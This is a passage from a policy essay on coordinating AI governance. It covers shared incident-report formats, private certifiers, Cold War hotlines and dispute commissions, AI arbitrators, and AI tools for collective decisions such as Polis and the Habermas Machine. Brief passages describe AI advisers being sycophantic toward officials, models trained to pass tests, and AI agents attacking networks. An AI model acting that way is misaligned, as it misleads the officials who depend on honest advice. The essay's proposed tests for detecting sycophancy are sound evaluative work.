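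A common form for incident reports could also be agreed now, because whatever AI can do in 2030, someone who receives a warning will want to know which system was involved, who runs it, what it reached, when the incident started and whether it has stopped. Reporting rules are already diverging. A 2025 California law set a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, while a New York law set a 72-hour deadline. Governments could keep different deadlines and still use the same form, which would let them count incidents across borders and notice when two reports describe the same failure.

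In computer security, the CVE list has given each publicly known software flaw its own number since 1999. The list is still in use, although the flaws have changed greatly. Its founders allowed only four digits for each year's flaws, so its managers had to lengthen the number in 2014. This was much easier than changing internet addresses, because the old numbers stayed valid and other software only had to accept extra digits. A new format should still leave room to grow.

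Specific tests go out of date quickly. Once developers have seen a test, they can train for it, on purpose or by accident, and a test that every model passes can't show which one is dangerous. Standards bodies generally review a standard at least once every five years, according to the AI Standards Hub, and the slowest AI Act standards will have taken almost that long to write. A list of test questions could be several generations of models behind by the time it is published or reviewed.

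Thresholds have the same problem. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that many earlier thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, because companies change more slowly. That seems sensible for rules on security and internal controls, though a regulator still needs a way to decide which companies to cover.

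A method for running tests can stay useful after the tests themselves are out of date. In 2024, Britain's AI safety institute released Inspect, a free program for running and recording tests of AI models. Researchers can add new tests without changing how they record the results. A formal standard could likewise specify what testers must report and leave the tests to a smaller body, such as the network of safety institutes, that can replace them within weeks.

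### Private certifiers

Ball doubts that governments or ordinary standards bodies can keep up with rapid advances in AI. Ball proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. These bodies would compete on cost, methods and technical standards. Participation would be voluntary for developers, but those that took part would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models.

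A private certifier could change its rules without a 12-week vote and could pay salaries closer to those at AI companies than the IAEA can. If one approach turned out badly, others would already be in use. The scheme would still need legislation to authorise the certifiers and grant the legal protection, so it could not start immediately.

Private checks can work across borders, as they do in shipping. Organisations called classification societies have inspected ships since the eighteenth century. Many governments authorise them to do official safety inspections, and ports around the world accept their certificates. An AI certifier could work similarly for countries that already trust one another, but China would be unlikely to let an American certifier examine its companies' models. The legal protection would also stop at the border, since an American law cannot prevent someone in France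 from suing in a French court.

The main objection is that certifiers depend on the companies they judge. Shipowners pay the classification societies and can switch to another, so a strict society risks losing business. Ball says the proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. In shipping, governments reduce this risk by having port officials inspect ships too, and European ports publish how well each society's ships perform. AI has no such second check, and under the companies' White House commitment, auditors would report their findings only to each company's own board.

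A certifier can also follow its procedures and still miss a dangerous product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with unapproved industrial silicone until 2010. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality management system, the procedures the company was supposed to follow. TÜV made eight visits in about ten years, all announced in advance, and did not test the implants. The first finished standard for the AI Act also covers quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standard may well make companies more careful, but a certificate based on it would not show that a particular model is safe.

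Legal protection for certified developers makes careless certification more serious, because people harmed by misuse could lose the right to sue the developer. The protection would be easier to justify if a regulator could withdraw it quickly and the certifier were liable for its own negligence.

Formal standards bodies have problems with capture and accountability too. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) warns that badly made standards "entrench incumbents". APA News' *World Bank urges trade standards for economic growth* reports that developing countries take part in fewer than a third of ISO's technical committees on average. According to the European Ombudsman, a complaint about the AI Act standards questioned the transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on their AI committee. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development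 of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed on 27 November, when the first standard was already in force.

The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning will probably start work before CEN and CENELEC finish theirs. Its rules could spread as quickly as MCP did, simply because those three companies use them. Governments that want a say in how the industry counts computation or reports incidents would do best to ask for one before the body publishes the first version of its rules.

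## Emergency channels and forums for settling disputes

A shared form for incident reports helps only if the report reaches someone who can act on it in time. An emergency channel carries a warning and a reply within minutes or hours, so that a misunderstanding doesn't grow into a conflict. A dispute forum decides afterwards who broke a rule or owes compensation, which usually takes months or years. The channel must work before the emergency, but governments have sometimes created a successful forum after the damage.

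### The missile crisis and the hotline

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy and his advisers argued in secret for six days before he announced a naval blockade. His brother Robert, the attorney general, thought this time had been essential. He wrote in *Thirteen Days* (1969) that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". According to the Belfer Center's *Fifty Years After Cuban Missile Crisis*, his private papers show he had no doubt that a choice within the first 48 hours would have been an air strike. At the tenfold speed that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, the whole crisis would have been over in less than 48 hours.

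Robert Kennedy is not an ideal witness. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces a lasting heroic view of his role to this memoir. The memoir's editor later admitted cutting evidence of an explicit deal to remove American missiles from Turkey. But the claim about time is easier to believe, because White House recordings show that most of the advisers leaned towards an air strike on the first day.

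Slow messages made the Cuban missile crisis worse. American officials needed more than 12 hours to process one 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and a second arrived before they finished, according to *In Case of Emergency*. Both governments had proposed better communications earlier in 1962, but only as part of plans for general disarmament. In December, the United States proposed the idea separately from disarmament, according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a State Department history. The two countries signed an agreement in June 1963 and tested the hotline on 30 August, ten months after the crisis and 16 months after the first American proposal.

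The two governments had to agree on a cable route and a backup radio link, and exchange teleprinters and encoding machines. Each promised to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. They chose text because phone calls between leaders would have depended on hurried interpreting, as the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains. The hotline cut the time to send a message from hours to minutes but let the recipient read it carefully before replying. Operators tested it every day. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington and Moscow used it almost two dozen times, partly to explain American fleet movements that might have looked hostile.

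A hotline is useless if the other side doesn't answer. North Korea ignored South Korea's calls for almost two years from February 2016. South Korea and China opened lines between their navies and air forces in 2008, but reportedly used them only a few times and never in a simulated crisis. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The new US–China channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way.

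Regular use of an emergency channel probably helps. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had separate centres for exchanging routine notices under arms treaties, which gives staff practice. An AI channel could similarly carry notices of planned security tests that the other side might mistake for attacks.

### Rules for ships that meet at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships sometimes bumped each other, and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. The two countries then reached the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two rounds of talks, in October 1971 and May 1972. Waiting for the Soviet reply took 32 of the 50 months between proposal and signature.

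The agreement bans simulated attacks and shining lights at the bridges of the other side's ships. Ships use standard signals when they manoeuvre close together, and each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. Naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals, pass on complaints, and the two navies meet every year to review them. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that negotiators settled on general rules of conduct instead of minimum distances, but agreed that they could revisit the question of distances.

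In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had repeatedly harassed the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that American officials considered postponing that year's annual review in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and that postponing it might let the Soviets claim the agreement was broken. The American delegation went to Moscow in May but turned down the lavish entertainment.

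In 1983 US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans had raised patterns of harassment at the yearly meetings under the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, "those practices stopped". The US Navy had also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Two years later Lehman said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He was responsible for one of the two navies, so he may not have been impartial, and other changes may have contributed to the decline. The agreement did not prevent every confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea.

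The agreement was relatively easy to keep because it did not limit the size of either fleet, and both countries' sailors benefited from avoiding collisions. Developers and security agencies could adopt similar rules for AI agents that meet on a network, such as a standard signal for "stop and contact my operator". That would be much easier than agreeing on which models each side may train.

### A commission that met in private

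The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, created a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss suspected violations. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and advisers, who usually met in Geneva. The commission could not impose penalties, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. Both governments had to agree to every settlement.

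The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) gives dates for many of the early disputes. The table adds two later cases from Podvig and Woolf's *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (2019). The later of the two arose under another treaty with its own commission.

| Complaint | Raised | Ended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
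| Obsolete American missile launchers | Early 1975 | Mid-1975 | United States supplied information |
| New Soviet missile silos | 1973 | Early 1977 | United States accepted that they were control centres |
| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | 1983 | September 1989 | Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it |
| Russian 9M729 cruise missile | 2013 | August 2019 | No settlement; the treaty ended |

Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, testified that privacy let each side ask about suspicious activity without outsiders immediately concluding that the treaty was falling apart. Asking privately was harder in the early 1980s. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the commission's role shrank during President Reagan's first term, as public accusations of Soviet cheating increased.

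The Krasnoyarsk radar was in the middle of Siberia, although the treaty required such radars to be on a country's borders and face outwards. The Soviet Union claimed that the radar was for tracking satellites, but Soviet representatives later conceded to the commission that it would track them poorly. Podvig and Woolf attribute the settlement partly to clear evidence and partly to Soviet hopes for a new treaty on long-range weapons. Stefanovich (2020) adds in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes* that Moscow wanted to keep the United States in the existing treaty.

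The dispute over the cruise missile had neither advantage. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, the United States did not identify the missile until late 2017, and neither government was firmly committed to saving the treaty. Their commission first met formally to discuss the missile in late 2016, about three years after the first complaint.

When both sides want to avoid a dispute, even a probable violation may have a simple solution. In the 2000s Russia put several warheads on a type of missile that was supposed to carry one. The United States chose not to object, and the two countries agreed that Russia would mark the new version's container with a red box so that inspectors could treat it as a different missile.

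### Whether dispute bodies make agreements last

Budlong's master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (2021), tested whether arms control agreements with dispute bodies last longer. Budlong started with 48 agreements, kept the 29 that had entered into force, and recorded whether each had a dispute body, verification provisions, a nuclear-armed member and a way to transfer technology. Agreements that had lasted more than 24 years counted as long-lived. Budlong used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of these features that went with long life.

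The thesis found that having a dispute body was sufficient but not necessary for an agreement to last a long time. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The seven agreements that did not fit the pattern all took effect in 1997 or later, so none could have lasted more than 24 years by 2021. Budlong acknowledges that the remaining agreements all count as long-lived, so they cannot show whether a dispute body made a difference.

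How long an agreement lasts is also a poor measure of whether it settles disputes. The thesis counts the treaty that collapsed over the Russian cruise missile as a success because it lasted 31 years. It also treats weak and strong dispute bodies the same, and counts an agreement as still in force if another replaced it. Budlong's recommendation to include dispute bodies in future agreements is sensible, but the case histories support it better than the statistics do.

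### How the WTO lost its appeal judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995, had a much stronger process for settling disputes than the arms treaties because a losing government could not veto a ruling. A panel heard each case first, and either side could appeal to the Appellate Body, whose seven members sat in groups of three. The official timetable allowed about a year for a panel's ruling and another three months for an appeal, though many cases took longer.

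Appointing appeal judges still required every member's consent. Kaushik and Renu report that the United States began blocking appointments in 2016, complaining that the judges had gone beyond what the treaties said. By December 2019 only one judge remained. American objections continued under presidents of both parties, and the US trade office (USTR) said in *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) that nobody had addressed its "fundamental concerns".

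A government that loses before a WTO panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The United States did this in February 2026 after losing a case about its tax credits, Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. That month it also blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal by 130 countries to fill the vacancies. It has now done so 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

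Some WTO members have set up a temporary appeal system that binds only those who join. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, hope it will eventually cover all members, but expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years. Indonesia declined an EU invitation and instead appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no sitting members, according to *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*. India has also stayed out, arguing that a successful alternative would reduce the pressure on Washington. Dispute panels still work, and on 24 November members considered Brazil's request for a panel on US duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

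The WTO's founders could have let judges stay until their successors arrived, or let a neutral official fill vacancies. Either rule would have kept the Appellate Body open, but the United States would still have objected to its rulings and might have ignored them or left the WTO.

### A tribunal created after a rupture

In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. President Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. In January 1981 Algeria brokered a deal that freed the hostages and created the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which hears claims over broken contracts and seized property.

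Iran and the United States each appointed three of the tribunal's nine judges. If those six could not agree on the other three, an outside official chose them. The deal also put $1 billion of Iran's money into an account to pay successful American claimants, and Iran had to top it up when it ran low. Neither government had to trust the other to appoint neutral judges, and Americans who won did not have to wait for Iran to pay.

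The tribunal survived much hostility. In 1984 two Iranian judges physically attacked a Swedish colleague, which halted the tribunal's work for months. It has closed more than 3,900 cases, most by the mid-1990s. Some claims between the two governments were still open more than forty years after the deal.

The negotiators adapted arbitration rules that the UN had published in 1976, and had the Permanent Court of Arbitration, founded in 1899, name the official who would fill vacant seats. They also had unusual leverage, since Iran held the hostages and the United States held the money. Friendlier countries can set up a tribunal with less leverage. The United States complained to Canada in 1927 about fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, and the two agreed on a tribunal in 1935. It gave its final decision in 1941.

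### Which AI disputes could wait for a forum

| Dispute | When a response is needed | What has to exist beforehand | What can come later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by an AI agent of unclear origin | Minutes to days | Contacts, message formats, rehearsals, activity logs | Inquiry into who was responsible |
| Alleged breach of a training limit | Days to weeks | Standing commission, deadlines, rules for a pause | Decision on lasting penalties |
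| Damage across borders | Months to years | Activity logs, money or insurance to pay claims | Tribunal |

The 1963 hotline connected heads of government because they controlled the missiles. Companies usually control AI agents, so a channel for handling AI attacks of unclear origin also has to reach someone on duty at the developer or data centre who can shut the agent down. Governments need someone on duty too, as the Medicare intrusion showed. Both sides would need codes to authenticate messages, because AI can imitate an official's voice or writing.

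If an AI agent attacks a country, the government may not believe a rival that denies controlling the agent, and no tribunal could settle the question within hours. The rival would help more by cutting off the servers the attack is coming from, which the victim can observe. The two governments could agree beforehand that doing this is not an admission of guilt. Investigators could then take the following months to work out who was responsible, provided someone had kept the logs.

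A forum for disputes over breaches of a training limit should exist before the first dispute arises. A forbidden training run could be over within months, but the United States and Russia took about three years to hold their first formal meeting on the cruise missile that the United States said violated the INF Treaty. An AI commission would have to meet within days of a complaint, and the disputed chips would have to stay idle while it reviewed the evidence.

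A rival could abuse that rule. If each complaint stopped a site for 14 days, one complaint a month would keep it idle for 46% of the year. The agreement could limit the number of complaints, or require the accuser to idle an equal amount of its own computing power until the commission finished. Governments would find such terms much easier to accept before either had accused the other.

**Damage across borders.** Tribunals that award compensation can usually be set up after the damage occurs. If an American company's AI agent disabled a hospital network in Brazil, the two governments could create a claims tribunal the following year, as long as both consented. But by then the company might have gone bankrupt or deleted its records, so rules on insurance and record-keeping are more urgent than the tribunal.

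### Would a losing party accept an AI arbitrator?

An AI arbitrator could read a million pages of evidence in a day and might be fairer than government-appointed judges. Some private parties already accept AI arbitration. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews the result.

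The main difficulty in settling disputes between governments is that a government generally has no legal duty to obey an arbitrator it never agreed to. *The Dispute Settlement Mechanisms in Major Multilateral Treaties* (Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang, 2018) describes some treaties that let states opt out of compulsory third-party rulings and others that bind only states that opt in.

A state may reject a ruling even if it earlier consented to the process. The Philippines took China to arbitration in 2013 under the law of the sea convention, which China had ratified. China refused to take part and rejected the ruling in 2016. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Both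 governments argued that the judges had no authority over the dispute. That argument would be much stronger against rulings by an AI whose authority they had never accepted.

Once a dispute has begun, agreeing on an AI to settle it could be harder than agreeing on a human. Each side could run a candidate model on the facts hundreds of times and reject any that tended to rule against it. Before a dispute, neither side knows which of them will be the accuser, so both have more reason to choose a fair model. As with AI that enforces a deal, they would also need a way to check that nobody had altered the model.

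AI could help sooner in roles where neither government is bound by its findings. Both governments could give the same evidence to several models and compare the results before their commission met. For binding decisions, they could agree now on a neutral official to choose arbitrators when the two sides cannot agree on them, as Iran and the United States did. That official could later choose an AI if both sides had approved it. The governments could test candidate models on old cases, but would need some that were not in the models' training data.

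## Tools for collective decisions

Governments could reject an AI arbitrator's ruling because they never agreed to obey it. Tools for collective decisions face a milder version of this problem. They help a group work out what its members want, but another body usually decides whether to act on the answer. Most of these processes have four steps:

1. Participants state their views in a meeting, a survey or an app.
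2. A facilitator or a program groups or summarises those views.
3. Someone proposes statements or policies, and participants rate them.
4. A body with authority, such as a parliament, acts on the result or ignores it.

AI has made the middle two steps much faster. The last one depends on law and politics, which AI has hardly changed so far.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly needs no special software. Organisers choose members by lottery so the group resembles the population. Members hear evidence from experts and discuss it, often over several weekends, before voting on recommendations.

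The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies have trouble combining equal influence, mass participation and careful discussion. A referendum gives millions of people an equal vote but doesn't require them to discuss the issue. An assembly lets its members discuss the issue as equals, but it has room for only a few people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay by some of the researchers who built the best-known AI mediator, uses this trilemma to judge AI mediation tools.

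Governments have treated the results of such processes very differently.

| Process | Members | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, abortion, 2016–2018 | 99 and a chair | Parliament, then voters | A referendum removed the constitutional ban |
| South Korea, two nuclear reactors, 2017 | 471 | The government, which had promised to follow the result | Construction resumed |
| France, climate, 2019–2020 | 150 | The president and parliament | Some proposals became law, many in weaker form |

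The South Korean result is the most impressive of these because President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on cancelling the reactors. In France, President Macron had promised to pass on the proposals "without filter", but he rejected three almost at once. The French members had studied their subject for months, so a lack of careful discussion probably doesn't explain the rejections. Macron's promise had no legal force, and he faced few consequences for breaking it.

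### Mapping opinions with Polis

Polis is a web platform where thousands of people can write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to each other, which leaves less room for abuse. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements with support in every group.

Apart from a small correction for groups with few votes, Polis scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees:

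**score = a₁ × a₂ × a₃ × …**

Suppose that 800 participants fall into one group and 200 into another.

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everyone agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| B | 65% | 70% | 66% | 0.46 |

An ordinary vote would put A first, while Polis ranks B far ahead. Neither rule is mistaken. The Polis rule suits a divided society that needs a policy both sides can accept, but it also lets a small group hold back something most people want.

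Polis is best known for its use in Taiwan. In 2014 protesters occupied the legislature there for three weeks over a trade deal with China. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White credit a community of volunteer programmers with helping to defuse the crisis. vTaiwan, a public consultation platform, later used the same tools, including Polis. Taiwan then made these practices part of the work of a digital ministry, which opened in 2022, eight years after the protests.

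The largest recent trial with available figures took place around Bowling Green, Kentucky, in 2025. According to Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 residents voted 1,034,868 times in 33 days, or about 131 times each, on what their county should be like in 2050. The ideas they strongly supported included new arts venues and better roads.

Reading so many statements used to be a serious obstacle. Darshana Narayanan, who managed the project locally, told the Bowling Green Daily News in *BG 2050* that it was a painful and sometimes costly job for a human facilitator. Language models from Google's Jigsaw unit did much of the reading and sorted the statements into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. But the rest of the planning still took time. Eight groups of volunteers had been meeting monthly on different subjects, and a steering committee had to help combine their recommendations. Warren County's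 *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) is dated the end of April 2026, more than a year after the online vote.

The participants were also volunteers, who may care more about local politics than their neighbours do. A national follow-up called We the People tried to avoid this problem. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* describes a sample of about 2,500 people, chosen at random from every congressional district and balanced by age, race, party and education.

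### The Habermas Machine

Polis finds agreement among statements that people have already written. An AI mediator can write new ones. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested one that they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who is known for his work on free public discussion. Each round took about 15 minutes:

1. Up to five people each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
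2. One language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. The system combined these predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the group the leading drafts.
5. Participants ranked those drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner.
6. The system used the criticisms to write new drafts, and participants ranked them and chose between the old winner and the new one.

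In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI's statements at just over 56%, a modest margin over the 50% that would be a tie. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions.

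A further test convened a virtual citizens' assembly from a representative sample of the British population. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that every group discussed the same nine questions, three per session. The machine did about as well with this sample as with the earlier volunteers.

These are good results for a first attempt, but the setting was easy. The participants never talked to each other, heard no experts and had no say over any real policy. The human mediators were people playing that role for the study, so the results are weak evidence of how the machine would compare with professional diplomats. The machine also relies on people stating their views honestly. A negotiator who learned how it worked might exaggerate to pull the final text towards their side.

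Some critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered towards consensus. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships that make democratic participation worthwhile. This objection is stronger for a divided town than for a committee that only has to agree on the wording of a document, but even diplomats may need to trust each other later to carry out what they agreed.

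Small groups also need AI the least. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. Participants could read the statements from every level, which they could not do if one model processed all 1,000 opinions at once.

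How people are grouped into tables and clusters would matter a great deal. If each level adopted its majority view, a view could win with the support of six of the ten people at six of the ten tables in six of the ten clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. A mediator looking for common ground wouldn't follow majorities so mechanically. Random seating would also make such an extreme result very unlikely, but someone would have to prove to the losing side that the seating was random.

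### What trials since 2025 add

California has gone further than most governments in giving these tools a legal basis. In February 2025 it announced Engaged California, which first asked people affected by the Los Angeles fires how the state should help them recover and produced 19 recommendations. A second trial asked state employees how to make government more efficient, and more than 1,450 took part, according to the California Governor's Office in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026).

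The third trial, opened to all residents in May 2026, was about AI. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports more than 2,700 participants in surveys and live discussions, or fewer than one Californian in 14,000. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the ideas with the strongest support: accountability for AI companies that cause harm, protection from AI's demand for resources, and rules on where people may use AI safely. An ordinary opinion poll might have produced a similar list.

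The law that followed may be the more important result. Its text, in CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026), establishes the programme from January 2027 if the legislature funds it. Outside organisations that help fund the programme cannot choose the topics or take part in the discussion. The state can still reject the recommendations, but each year officials must report which platform they used and why, what participants recommended, and whether the state carried out earlier recommendations.

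A statute also makes the programme harder for a later governor to drop, which matters because Newsom leaves office the month the law takes effect. The legal mandate will begin 23 months after the first announcement, even though the software was usable almost from the start.

Other studies show faults that a government would want to know about before relying on such tools. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans and 4,500 human judgements of AI-written summaries, and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority views. The Habermas Machine had the opposite fault, giving minorities somewhat more than their share of influence once it had incorporated their criticisms. This may be because it predicts a vote for every participant, whereas an ordinary summary can leave someone out unnoticed.

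People may also refuse to use the tools. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. But they were reacting to a description and never saw what the AI produced. People may be more willing to accept help that leaves them in charge. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) reports that when researchers added AI to an existing German discussion platform in 2025, recommending relevant comments raised participation without making users feel less in control.

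A more radical answer to low participation is to let AI take part on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that AI mediators can already combine thousands of opinions, so the remaining limit is how much time people will spend reading and writing. It proposes AI representatives that discuss a subject for them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested AI agents built from the survey answers of South Koreans in the 2017 reactor process. It put the agents through the same steps and compared them with the real panel at each stage. It concluded that agents can appear to deliberate without matching the public's views or being moved by each other's arguments. A convincing transcript is therefore poor evidence that the AI has represented anyone.

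### Forecasts and advice for officials

Officials need help with questions of fact as well as opinion, and AI is already strong on the factual ones. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how far the bots trailed in each season.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
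|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well. The summer gap of 0.26 points per question was a statistical tie. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 using a different test, which compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records.

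The choice of AI still makes a large difference. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots did about 12 points worse than the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A ministry that bought an average system would therefore get much worse advice than the headline result suggests.

These contests provide the kind of scored record that MacAskill and Moorhouse thought could lead people to trust AI, at least on questions resolved within months. A foreign ministry could reasonably use a good bot today to estimate how likely a parliament is to ratify a treaty by a given date. It would have less reason to trust the same bot to predict which of two treaties would work better over thirty years, because no contest could score that forecast.

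AI could also help officials explore the likely effects of a policy before they choose it. Forethought's *Strategic awareness tools design sketches* calls this "scenario planning on tap". Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that AI could keep track of far more information in negotiations with many parties than human staff could.

A mediator like the Habermas Machine might draft parts of a treaty, if the parties first agreed to use it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that they could use it only in the opening phase and leave the most important terms to ordinary diplomacy. That seems sensible, although drafting is rarely what delays a treaty, as earlier sections showed.

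### What accuracy does not settle

Even a perfect forecast can leave a decision open. Suppose an AI adviser correctly tells a cabinet that pausing a powerful new system for six months would cut the risk of a disaster from 3% to 1%. The disaster would kill ten million people. The pause would also delay a medical treatment, and 200,000 patients would die waiting for it.

The pause would save 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 200,000 lives on average, but exactly as many people would die because of it. Two ministers could accept this forecast and still disagree about the pause. One might say that a government's first duty is to prevent catastrophes, while the other might refuse to let identifiable patients die to reduce a small risk. They could not use more computing power to find out who is right, though a good adviser could show each of them what their principle would imply in other cases.

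Collective decisions also require someone with the right to make them. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) describes a possible constitutional convention that governments would call once AI reached an agreed level of ability. A thousand people, drawn from each country in proportion to its population, would decide how to handle the rest of an intelligence explosion. They would use approval voting, in which each person can support any number of options.

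If seats were allocated by current population, India would have about 180 of the thousand, China about 170 and the United States about 40. An American government would probably prefer to allocate them by something else, such as computing power, while India would have good reason to insist on population. Voting software can't settle this dispute, because the dispute is about whose votes the software should count. It also gets harder to settle as it becomes clearer who will lead in AI, for the same reason that power-sharing agreements get harder to reach.

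Forethought also expects strong incentives to hand parts of politics over to AI, including drafting, negotiating and persuading. This could happen without any formal decision. A minister who overrules an accurate AI adviser and turns out to be wrong will look foolish, so ministers may stop overruling it. Requiring a named official to give reasons for each major decision would keep someone answerable to voters, though it would not stop ministers from deferring to AI.

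### How the operator can steer the result

Whoever runs a collective-decision tool makes choices that most participants never see.

| Choice | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Wording of the question | "Should we slow AI down?" and "Should we let rivals overtake us?" invite different answers |
| Recruitment | Volunteers may hold stronger views than the public |
| Summary | Minority views can disappear |
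| Rule for combining votes | Statement A wins an ordinary vote, while statement B wins on Polis |
| Division into groups | A well-placed minority can beat a majority |
| Publication | An operator can delay or bury an unwelcome finding |

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and another part of Google supplied the AI for Bowling Green. Google's role is a minor concern when the subject is bus routes, but it would be a serious one if the public were deciding how strictly to regulate Google. California's rule against funders choosing topics addresses part of the danger, but a company can also influence the result by supplying the model.

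Publishing the code and the anonymous votes would let outsiders repeat the calculation. If a language model summarizes the opinions, outsiders should also run the same opinions through models from rival companies and compare the summaries. If one model consistently softens criticism of AI companies, the comparison should reveal it.

Advice to officials needs a different test, because models can be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear. A ministry could give a model the same file on a treaty twice, changing only the minister's stated opinion. If the model's estimate of the chance of ratification rises from 40% to 60% when the minister likes the treaty, its advice is sycophantic. Officials would have to repeat the test after every update, since a new version may behave differently.

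### What can wait

There is a good case for leaving most of this until later. The Habermas Machine used a language model that was already old when the results were published. The amount of text that leading models could take in at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2024. Officials who learn a 2026 system may have to learn a new one in 2028. A clumsy early trial could also put the public off a later tool that works well.

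This is a strong argument against spending much on software now or naming a particular product in law. California's law instead defines the platform as whatever technology the programme needs, and requires officials to keep it up to date.

The argument for waiting is weaker for everything other than the software itself. AI already gives useful help with forecasting and summarising opinions. The remaining parts of the test for safe deferral are how long governments take to start using that help and how long they need to give it a proper role, and a better model wouldn't shorten either by much.

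Consultations need a legal mandate that specifies who may call them, which decisions they cover, and what the government must do with the results. Even a duty to reply within 90 days would improve on most current practice. California's modest mandate took almost two years, and one that bound several governments would probably take longer.

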